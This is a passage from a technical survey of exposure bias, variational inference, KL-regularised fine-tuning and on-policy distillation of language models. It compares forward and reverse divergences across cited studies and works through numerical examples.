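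Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors accumulate as a language model generates text. They had GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text stood in for the expert. They summed the KL divergence from this expert to the model over the generation steps, once on human text and once on the model's own text. Without exposure bias, the two totals would be equal. The total on the model's own text was 61% higher when the model always chose the most probable token, 70% higher with beam search (which looks for a probable sequence) and 39% higher with plain sampling.

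Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic and say it confirms the theory. The curve has that shape, but the error is far below the worst case. The bound of $H^2\varepsilon$ would allow a total several hundred times the error without accumulation, and they measured at most 1.7 times. The stand-in expert is also a weakness, because it learned from ordinary text and its predictions after pages of repetition may be unreliable. Always taking the top token creates repetitive prefixes that sampling would rarely produce, so some of the excess error comes from the decoding method.

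The two studies are compatible if errors make later predictions moderately worse but models can still recover to some extent. Having small models write free text is also an undemanding test, since many continuations are acceptable.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more demanding test, using a task with one right answer at each turn. Models had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models erred on later turns, and this affected larger models too. Models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided the effect. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is better evidence of exposure bias than a decline over time, which could come from the length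 of the context alone. The reasoning models also generate text token by token, so their results suggest that the weakness is not inherent to that method.

### The argument from $(1-e)^n$

A popular argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that long answers are bound to fail. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e=0.001$, that is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. The same calculation applies to Cundy and Ermon's chain and gives the careful driver a 30% chance of reproducing the expert's drive. The error rate in this calculation stays the same whatever the model has written, so the result does not depend on exposure bias.

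This argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, but some prompts are much harder than others. If half the prompts cause no errors and the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per token, the average rate is still 0.1%, but 57% of 1,000-token answers are correct instead of 37%. The argument also assumes that any departure from the reference makes the answer wrong, but most sentences can be worded in many ways. $e$ should therefore be the rate of mistakes that change the answer, which is lower than the rate of unexpected tokens.

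The most important assumption is that a mistake can never be undone. Suppose a model notices and repairs an existing mistake with probability $r$ at each step, by writing a correction if it has no backspace. In the long run, the probability that its answer is wrong at any given step is $e/(e+r)$, regardless of length. The table uses $e=0.001$ and $r=0.1$. In the last column, one mistake in a hundred cannot be repaired.

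| Tokens | No repair | All mistakes repairable | 1% of mistakes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 99% | 36% |

When the model can repair its mistakes, the chance that an answer is correct still declines exponentially with length, but the rate of decline depends only on the mistakes the model never fixes, which are much rarer. In the last column, an answer can be about a hundred times as long before its chance of being correct falls to the same level.

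Exposure bias affects this calculation through $r$. Under the original argument, the first mistake makes the answer wrong, so what the model does afterward doesn't matter. Once repair is possible, a model that reasons badly from a flawed context is less likely to recover. If $r$ drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of correct answers in the third column falls from 99% to 91%. An error rate measured on correct prefixes contains no information about $r$, so it cannot predict how well a model will do on long tasks.

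## Choosing the sampling distribution in variational inference

Statisticians also choose between two sources of training samples when they approximate a distribution they can't compute. Suppose a model gives the probability $p(z)$ of each possible cause $z$ and the probability $p(x\mid z)$ of data $x$ given that cause. Their product is the joint probability $p(z,x)$. The *posterior*, the probability of each cause given the data, is $p(z,x)/p(x)$, where the *evidence* $p(x)$ is the sum of $p(z,x)$ over all causes. That sum is often too large to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting $n$ data points into $K$ clusters, where the sum has $K^n$ terms, or about $5\times10^{47}$ for 100 points and three clusters. We can then compute the posterior only up to a constant factor.

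*Variational inference* approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(z)$. It relies on the identity

$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(z,x)-\log q(z)\big]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

which follows from writing $p(z,x)$ as $p(z\mid x)\,p(x)$. If two causes have joint probabilities 0.06 and 0.02, the log evidence is $\ln0.08=-2.53$. An even split $q$ has a lower bound of −2.67 and a KL divergence of 0.14 from the true posterior, which is 75% and 25%. The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound lowers the reverse KL by the same amount, and we never need $p(x)$.

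Reverse KL is convenient here because we can estimate it with samples from $q$, which we chose to be easy to sample. Estimating forward KL would require samples from the posterior.

The drawback is that $q$ can miss modes, as in the earlier two-mode example, and it usually understates uncertainty. *Beyond prediction* (2015) shows the second effect for a normal posterior with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a $q$ in which the unknowns are independent. The variance of unknown $k$ under $q$ is then $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}$. For two unknowns with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, that is 0.19, so error bars are less than half as wide as they should be. Forward KL would give the correct variance of 1. The averages under $q$ are less affected, and *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that, with plentiful data, point estimates from this kind of approximation are essentially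 as accurate as maximum likelihood.

### A policy gradient for reverse KL

Let $\phi$ be the parameters of $q$. To lower the reverse KL, we differentiate $\sum_z q_\phi(z)[\log q_\phi(z)-\log p(z,x)]$. Since $\nabla q_\phi=q_\phi\nabla\log q_\phi$, and the probabilities always sum to one, the result is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathrm{KL}=-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(z)\big],\qquad R(z)=\log p(z,x)-\log q_\phi(z)$$

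This is the REINFORCE gradient from sequence training, with $z$ as the action and $R(z)$ as the reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, $R(z)$ falls as $q$ gives the sample more probability. *Black Box Variational Inference* (2014) uses this *score-function* gradient because it requires the value of $\log p(z,x)$ but not its derivative, so the same code works for many models.

When $z$ is continuous, we can often write a sample as a smooth function of the parameters and separate noise, such as $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, and differentiate through it. This *reparameterised* gradient also uses the slope of $\log p(z,x)$, which gives the direction to move each sample. To see how much this helps, suppose $q$ and the target are both normal with $d$ independent dimensions, each with variance 1, and their means differ by 1 in every dimension. The true gradient with respect to each mean is 1, and the table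 gives the variance of a one-sample estimate.

| Dimensions | Score function | Score function minus average reward | Reparameterised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 36 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,601 | 101 | 1 |

Subtracting the average reward, called a *baseline*, removes much of the noise without changing the expected gradient. The reparameterised gradient isn't always better. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) says that it becomes noisy when the function is rough, as in long time series where small changes grow. It also doesn't apply directly to discrete choices such as tokens, though *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) tries to extend it.

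### Wake–sleep and the reverse mismatch

Optimising a new $q$ for every observation is slow, so an *inference network* $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ learns to output an approximate posterior for any $x$. The *wake–sleep* algorithm trains this network alongside the model $p_\theta(z,x)$. In the wake phase, the network infers a cause $z$ for each real observation $x$, and the model learns to give the pair $(z,x)$ high probability. In the sleep phase, the model generates a $z$ and then an $x$ from it, and the network learns by maximum likelihood to recover $z$ from $x$.

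These generated pairs, often called dreams, come with correct labels. Sleep training minimises the forward KL from the model's posterior to the network, averaged over data the model generates. The network must then interpret real data, which can differ greatly from the model's data early in training. Imitation learning has the reverse mismatch, because a cloned policy trains on real data and then acts on states it produces itself.

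To train on real data, we need causes for it, and there is no expert to supply them. *Reweighted wake–sleep*, which Bornschein and Bengio (2014) introduced in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, draws $K$ guesses from the network for each real $x$ and gives guess $z_k$ the weight

$$w_k=\frac{p_\theta(z_k,x)}{q_\phi(z_k\mid x)}$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to one and trains the network on the weighted guesses. The weights correct for the network sampling some causes too often, but only if there are enough guesses. Suppose two causes are equally likely and the network samples the first 90% of the time. With one guess, the rescaled weight is always 1, so the average training target for the first cause is still 90%. It falls to 83% with two guesses, 70% with five and 56% with 20.

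*Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek et al., 2018) compares training on dreamed and real data for models that make discrete choices. On images containing up to two handwritten digits, training on real data with weighted guesses beat a method based on the score-function gradient, and it improved further with more guesses. On sentences from a small grammar, training on dreamed data worked better because the network's guessed parse trees rarely produced the observed sentence, so nearly all the guesses were useless.

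A third experiment used 20 clusters and a model that initially gave the later ones almost no probability. With two guesses per observation, sleep training converged to a model with no clusters beyond the tenth. The model never generated samples from the missing clusters, so the network never learned to recognise them, which left the model with no examples of them to learn from. Training on real data with two guesses also lost some clusters. Le and colleagues fixed this by drawing 20% of the guesses uniformly from all clusters and adjusting the weights to match.

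Uniform guesses are less useful when there are many hidden variables, because few random combinations are plausible. *Massively Parallel Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Heap, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) cites a result that the number of samples needed for good weights grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables. The paper's method draws $K$ values for each of $n$ variables and considers all $K^n$ combinations, using the model's independence structure to avoid listing them.

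### Simulating near the observation

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters $\theta$ into data $x$, but no formula for $p(x\mid\theta)$. They can draw parameters from the prior $p(\theta)$, run the simulator, and train a network by maximum likelihood to predict $\theta$ from $x$. This is sleep training with a fixed simulator as the model. If they care about only one real observation $x_o$, most of these simulations are wasted on parameters that are unlikely to have produced it. *Sequential neural posterior estimation* (SNPE) reduces this waste by using each round's estimate of the posterior as the *proposal* $\tilde p(\theta)$ for the next round's parameters.

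Changing the proposal also changes what the network learns. Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference*, show that the network converges to a distribution proportional to

$$p(\theta\mid x)\,\frac{\tilde p(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$$

Suppose two parameter values are equally likely beforehand and the observation is twice as likely under the first. The correct odds are 2 to 1. Without a correction, the second round gives 4 to 1 and the third gives 8 to 1, because each round counts the same observation again.

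DAgger does not need this correction because it changes which states the learner trains on, but not the expert's correct action in a given state. SNPE changes how often each answer occurs, which changes the correct prediction for a given $x$. Because both $\tilde p$ and $p$ are known, there are several ways to make the correction.

| Method | Correction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SNPE-A | Divide out $\tilde p/p$ after training | Requires a normal proposal, and the result can have a negative variance |
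| SNPE-B | Weight each simulation by $p/\tilde p$ | Large weights make training noisy |
| SNPE-C | Multiply the network's estimate by $\tilde p/p$ inside the loss | The rescaling can be hard to compute |
| Truncated SNPE | Sample from the prior, cut down to a plausible region | The region must include all plausible parameters |

In the second round of the example, SNPE-B would weight simulations from the first value by 0.75 and those from the second by 1.5. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) explains that such weights vary more in later rounds, as the proposal moves away from the prior.

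SNPE-C, the method of Greenberg and colleagues, avoids a difficult integral by training the network to pick the parameters that produced $x$ from a short list. On a test problem with two crescent-shaped modes, it recovered both crescents after ten rounds of 1,000 simulations, while SNPE-B missed their shape. *Machine Learning-Informed 3+1 Sterile Neutrino Global Fits using Posterior Density Estimation* (2025) uses SNPE-C to look for the sterile neutrino, a hypothetical particle.

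The multiple-choice test depends only on the relative probabilities of the listed parameters, so the network can put probability on values the prior rules out. Truncated SNPE avoids this cause of the leak by using the ordinary loss. This works because its proposal is proportional to the prior inside the plausible region, which *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes as leaving the posterior for $x_o$ approximately unchanged. The network can still put some probability outside the prior's range, and *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) notes that users have to reject those samples.

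### Choosing actions by inference

The same tools apply to behaviour if we treat good performance as evidence. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents this approach, called *control as inference*, with a whole trajectory $\tau$ as the hidden variable. Conditioning on success makes each trajectory's probability proportional to its prior probability times $\exp(r(\tau))$, where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward.

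If the environment is deterministic, we can use this posterior unchanged. If it is stochastic, exact conditioning makes lucky events too probable, as in the earlier short-cut example. Variational inference fixes this by requiring $q$ to combine a policy with the environment's real transition probabilities. The transitions then cancel in the KL divergence, and the best $q$ uses the maximum causal entropy policy. Levine's framework assumes the environment is known. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modification, K-learning, for agents that must also learn the environment's dynamics.

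Text generation is deterministic, so language models need no such correction. For a language model $\pi$, the fine-tuning objective from earlier, reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the original model $\pi_0$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all responses $y$ add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read $\pi_0$ as a prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the fine-tuning objective as an evidence lower bound.

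Suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 70%, 25% and 5%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, we multiply these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 and rescale, which gives target probabilities of 40%, 39% and 21%.

| Policy, with $\beta=1$ | Average reward | KL from the original | Penalised objective | KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
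| Target | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.55 |

Apart from rounding, each objective equals 0.56 minus the last column. Without the penalty, the best policy always chooses C. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, and they conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. The identity can't show whether they are right, because both descriptions have the same optimum. It does separate choosing the target from reaching it, so better optimisation cannot fix a badly chosen reward or $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the target itself gives C a probability of 99.98%.

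The identity also covers imitation. If the reward is $\beta\log(p_T/\pi_0)$ for some teacher $p_T$, the target is the teacher. Because the target does not depend on training, we can also approximate it by sampling, for instance by generating many answers and rejecting most of the poor ones. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the identity to whole trajectories of agents whose underlying model is a black box.

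In practice, fine-tuning may stop far from the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL from the original model. In one result it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL but did not increase the true reward.

### Approaching the target by other divergences

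Reverse KL is not the only way to approach $\pi^*$. *Distributional policy gradients* minimise forward KL even though no one can sample from the target. They sample from the learner and weight each response by $p/\pi$, the target's probability divided by the learner's. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalise this to any f-divergence:

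$$\nabla D_f(\pi\,\Vert\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The quantity $-f'(\pi/p)$ acts as a reward. The table gives its value relative to a response for which $\pi$ and $p$ agree.

| Divergence | Response 100 times too common | Response 100 times too rare |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | 0.5 |
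| Jensen–Shannon | −0.68 | 3.9 |

The large forward-KL reward makes training noisy. In one test, Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write ordinary text that always contained a given word. The original model used "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every million texts, so at the start of training about one text in 125,000 had a weight of 125,000 and the rest had a weight of zero. Across four such words, the forward-KL version ended further from the target than the other versions, even when measured by forward KL. Reverse KL could not be used with a strict version of this constraint, because it is infinite whenever the learner can leave the word out.

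When the goal was positive sentiment, reverse KL gave the highest sentiment scores but the least varied text. Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise across the experiments, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same up to 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate test with a learner that had the same architecture as the target, reverse KL first reduced variety and then recovered it. This agrees with the earlier finding that a flexible model need not lose modes at its optimum.

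More recent work changes the divergence in the penalty, which also changes the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) replaces the reverse-KL penalty with a forward KL from the original model, estimated from that model's own answers, which are easy to sample. The penalty then amounts to behaviour cloning of the original model alongside the reward. In the three-answer example with $\beta=0.1$, a forward penalty leaves A with 3.5%, compared with about 0.000003% under a reverse penalty.

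Experiments are consistent with this difference. In *The Choice of Divergence*, forward-KL training preserved several solution styles, while reverse KL produced only one. Outside the training domain, models trained with reverse KL could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed. Retaining 3.5% of A is useful if A is a different valid method but harmful if A is a common mistake.

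### Variational tools for imitation

When the target is a human expert, we have samples but no density, so the reverse-KL gradient above is unavailable. Becker, Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Expected Information Maximization*, estimate the missing ratio with a classifier, as a GAN does, but avoid the contest between two networks. If $q_t$ is the current model and $p$ the expert's distribution, then

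$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q_t(x)}{p(x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q_t)$$

In each round, the method trains a classifier to distinguish expert samples from the model's, which gives the log-ratio, and then chooses the next $q$ to minimise the right side. Suppose $q_t$ and $p$ are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 3. The log-ratio is $4.5-3x$, so minimising its average alone would push the model's mean towards infinity. The KL term adds half the squared mean, which moves the minimum to 3, the mean of $p$. For mixtures of normals, a further bound lets the method update each component separately.

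Becker and colleagues compared reverse-KL fitting with maximum likelihood, fitted by the standard expectation-maximisation algorithm. In one task, a simulated arm with ten joints had to reach any point on a line. The maximum-likelihood mixtures averaged between solutions and missed the line even with many components. The reverse-KL mixtures reached parts of the line with few components, and covered more of it as components were added. In another task, paths around three obstacles had eight modes. Maximum likelihood did badly even with eight components because the fitting algorithm failed to find all the modes, so having too few components was not the only problem.

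On recorded traffic, maximum likelihood fitted the training data best, as expected, but with many components the reverse-KL model gave held-out data higher likelihood. The reverse-KL model also predicted fewer road users off the road in one dataset, but in the other it did so only when given a map of the road. The models in these tests generate a complete path or pose at once, so the results don't show whether the method prevents errors from compounding.

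Minimising reverse KL gives up some of the expert's behaviours. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel et al., 2017) presents a method meant to keep them all while still training on the learner's own states. The method first trains a *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder summarises each demonstration as a vector $z$ and a policy given $z$ learns to reproduce the actions. This stage maximises an evidence lower bound on the demonstrations' likelihood. The policy is then trained further with GAIL, except that each rollout imitates one demonstration, whose $z$ is given to both the policy and the discriminator.

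Ordinary GAIL has one reward for all behaviours, so a learner can earn a high reward by reproducing only a few of them. Here, each demonstration has its own reward. The demonstrations determine which behaviours the learner practises, and it practises them in the states its own actions lead to.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walker, using 1,200 demonstrations from 60 policies with different speeds and styles. The autoencoder's policy imitated some of them but did poorly overall, and GAIL alone blended the styles. The combined method matched the demonstrated speeds much more closely than the autoencoder. On a humanoid with six movement styles, the adversarial stage greatly reduced falls. The evidence for varied behaviour is weaker, since it comes mainly from videos. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) later reported separating behaviours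 better than this method and InfoGAIL, especially when the behaviours were distinct types rather than points on a continuous range.

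## Distilling language models on the student's own text

*On-policy distillation* trains a student language model on its own responses, using probabilities from a teacher model. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes a response $y$ to each prompt $x$ in a batch.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes the probability it would have given every token, with the student's text up to that point as the context.
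3. Each token gets a reward, $r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is 1.1. As in DAgger, the expert responds to states the learner has reached, but here it scores the learner's action instead of choosing its own. Training requires neither text written by the teacher nor a known correct answer.

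### What the token-by-token version leaves out

These rewards come from the reverse KL between whole responses. By the chain rule, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_T)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t r_t$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the total reward. The score-function gradient of that total is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}r_k\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

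The inner sum starts at $k=t$ because a token can't affect the rewards before it. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that practical versions keep only $r_t$ and treat the text so far as fixed. They therefore ignore how a token changes the rewards of later tokens.

Suppose a teacher starts half its proofs by induction and half by contradiction. The student can learn to match the teacher perfectly after an induction start, but after a contradiction start its divergence from the teacher stays at 1 nat however long it trains. Under the token-by-token objective, the student still chooses each start half the time, for a total divergence of 0.5 nats. The exact objective also includes the effect of each start on later divergence, so it reduces the share of proofs by contradiction to 27% and the total divergence to 0.38 nats.

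Zucchet and Linderman point out that dropping the later rewards biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. In a 4,000-token response, the exact gradient multiplies the first token's term by the sum of 4,000 rewards, most of which have little to do with that token.

### From MiniLLM to released models

Two methods published in 2024 gave on-policy distillation its present form. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues) minimises reverse KL over whole responses and is one of the few methods that keep the later rewards. *GKD*, or generalised knowledge distillation (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues), treats the student's text as fixed and lets the user choose the divergence, including weighted versions of Jensen–Shannon.

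According to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both methods compare the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. This makes training stable but takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a response of 30,000 tokens requires 4.5 billion probabilities from each model. In its October 2025 report *On-Policy Distillation*, the company Thinking Machines Lab scored only the token the student had written at each position, as in the four steps above. Existing reinforcement learning software can run this version with little change beyond a new reward.

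The main attraction of on-policy distillation is that it can take less computation than reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Thinking Machines Lab and the developers of Qwen3 in which it matched reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks with a tenth of the computation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually gives one reward for the final answer, whereas a teacher gives one for every token. However, distillation requires a stronger teacher, and training that teacher also takes computation.

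Besides DeepSeek-V4, released systems that use the method include Qwen3 and MiMo-V2-Flash, which learns from several expert models, according to Zhang and colleagues. In one experiment in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 21% to 48%. Its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 63%.

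### Choosing the writer and the divergence separately

Zucchet and Linderman investigated why students lose variety in on-policy distillation by testing all four combinations of training text source (student or teacher) and divergence (forward or reverse KL). They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems, using three larger Qwen3 models as teachers, and measured the entropy of the student's next-token predictions.

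Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, for every teacher and whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. On-policy sampling slightly increased entropy compared with training on the teacher's text, but its effect was two to three times smaller than that of the choice of divergence. The loss of diversity therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. Each setting had only one training run and all the models belong to one family, but the direction of the effect never changed.

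Jin and colleagues measured how much variety can disappear in on-policy distillation with reverse KL. After distillation, 6.8% of a student's tokens came from positions where its next-token entropy was at least 1, compared with 18.5% for the teacher. At such positions, a solution could often continue in several valid ways.

Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. To save memory, it computes the forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. With a student of 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.8 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 5.1 points higher. We would expect a larger gain over several attempts if the student had kept more ways of solving a problem. With a student of 0.6 billion parameters,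 the two gains were 1.2 and 1.4 points, so there was little sign of this effect.

They also argue that reverse KL gives unstable rewards when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy problem with 80 possible tokens, the student's most likely token changed 84 times with an uncertain teacher and 7 times with a confident one. This is weak evidence of instability, because an uncertain teacher's top tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so their order can change when those probabilities hardly move.

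The choice of divergence matters more in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student given extra information. This information makes the teacher's outputs less varied, the student learns to match them, and the next teacher starts from this less varied student. In Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry experiments, the student's entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher was a slowly moving average of past versions. Among the settings where entropy did not collapse, accuracy differed by only a few points.

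### When the student cannot copy the teacher

The classical explanation for why training on the student's own text should work better than fine-tuning on the teacher's is compounding error. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation using students that could represent their teacher. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, used the result as the teacher, and trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate it. Their tasks were GSM8K, harder competition problems, and Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target.

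On all three tasks, ordinary fine-tuning matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. Some responses could be thousands of tokens long, which is long enough for errors to compound. When the fine-tuning texts came from another source, the student fell well short of its expert. For GSM8K, that source was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems.

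They conclude that on-policy training helps when the student's model class does not contain the teacher. But the experiment can't separate the effect of representability from that of similarity in style, because a teacher trained from the student's own starting point is both representable and close to the student in style, while a much larger model is hard to represent and far from the student in style. The comparison also doesn't include on-policy training from the unrepresentable expert, and they rely on earlier work for the claim that on-policy training does better in that case.

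Their theory shows how fine-tuning can fail even with a single step. Suppose an expert answers 99.9% of questions with an insight the student can't reproduce, and 0.1% with longer working that the student can. Both kinds of answer are correct, but only one demonstration in a thousand shows the student anything it can use. In general, let $C$ be the largest ratio between the best student's probability for a response and the expert's. For some problem, every method that learns from $N$ demonstrations loses at least on the order of

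$$\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\Big\}$$

in expected reward. A student that writes its own long answers and asks how probable the expert finds them can avoid the factor $C$. It then depends on how often its starting model already produces good answers.

The expert's scores also have to rank the student's possible answers correctly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the expert's action is a point in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution centred at (−2, 2), and points above the horizontal axis earn a reward. Under reverse KL, a student that can move its centre only up and down settles at (0, 2) and succeeds 98% of the time. A student whose two coordinates must be equal settles at (0, 0) and succeeds 50% of the time. Neither student can copy the expert exactly, but only the second student's restriction shifts the vertical coordinate, which determines the reward.

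A better-matched teacher also helped in practice. Two 7-billion-parameter teachers separately trained the same smaller model on-policy. The better-matched teacher raised the student's average accuracy on AIME from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%.

A student can also earn nearly the same reward as its teacher without matching the teacher's text. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The difference in response lengths alone implies a total variation distance of at least 30% between the models, but their accuracy on AIME differed by only 5.5 points.

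### When the teacher makes mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer a different explanation. They assume that the student can represent a clean expert $\pi^*$ but only has access to a noisy version, which at each step follows a noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$:

$$\pi^*_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu$$

The aim is to match the clean expert. If noise always produces a wrong action, the chance that an $n$-step demonstration contains no mistake is again $(1-e)^n$. With 1% noise, this is 37% for 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the text after a mistake no longer shows what the clean expert would do, almost all of the long demonstrations are useless for learning the later steps.

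For cloning that takes the known noise into account, they prove that with high probability

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ limits how strongly the noise favours actions that the expert or the learner takes only rarely. It equals 1 for deterministic policies. In the worst case, no method that learns from recordings can avoid exponential growth with the horizon, even if the clean expert is deterministic and the learner knows the noise exactly.

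Interaction avoids this because the learner writes the text and asks the expert only to label each step, so a bad answer spoils one label, not the text. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of rounds that grows with $H^2$. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions, a related algorithm needs no knowledge of the noise, and its guarantee does not explicitly depend on the horizon.

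The experiments compared a practical version of NAIL with ordinary on-policy distillation. The main difference is that NAIL's student always writes its most likely token, while the ordinary student samples. In the first test, small transformers had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate results. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of error at each token, and after its first error all its answers were random. NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

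Ordinary on-policy distillation also failed in this set-up, because a student that samples soon makes an error, after which the expert's answers contain no information. Always taking the top token can keep the student on correct text, where the expert is right at least 80% of the time. With a clean expert, most methods worked and fine-tuning learned fastest.

The GSM8K test used Gemma 3 models, a teacher with 1 billion parameters and a student with 270 million. The clean expert was the teacher sampled at temperature 1, where it solved 60% of problems, and the noisy expert was the same teacher sampled at temperature 4, where it solved none. All the on-policy methods clearly beat fine-tuning when the teacher was clean, but only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything from the noisy teacher. Raising the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so the noisy teacher's distribution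 still contained the right preferences for a method that could extract them. A teacher that gave high probability to wrong answers would be a much harder test.

### Where the two explanations conflict

Sriraman and colleagues argue that misspecification can't be the full explanation, because on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning in practice even when the teacher is an RL-trained model with the same architecture as the student. Zhang and colleagues tested this setup and found no advantage for on-policy distillation. Their experiments are the more direct evidence on this question.

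The two papers also define success differently. If a student reproduces a noisy teacher, including its mistakes, Zhang and colleagues would count that as a success, while Sriraman and colleagues would count it as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also excluded unlikely tokens when they evaluated their models, which removes some noise from both teacher and student.

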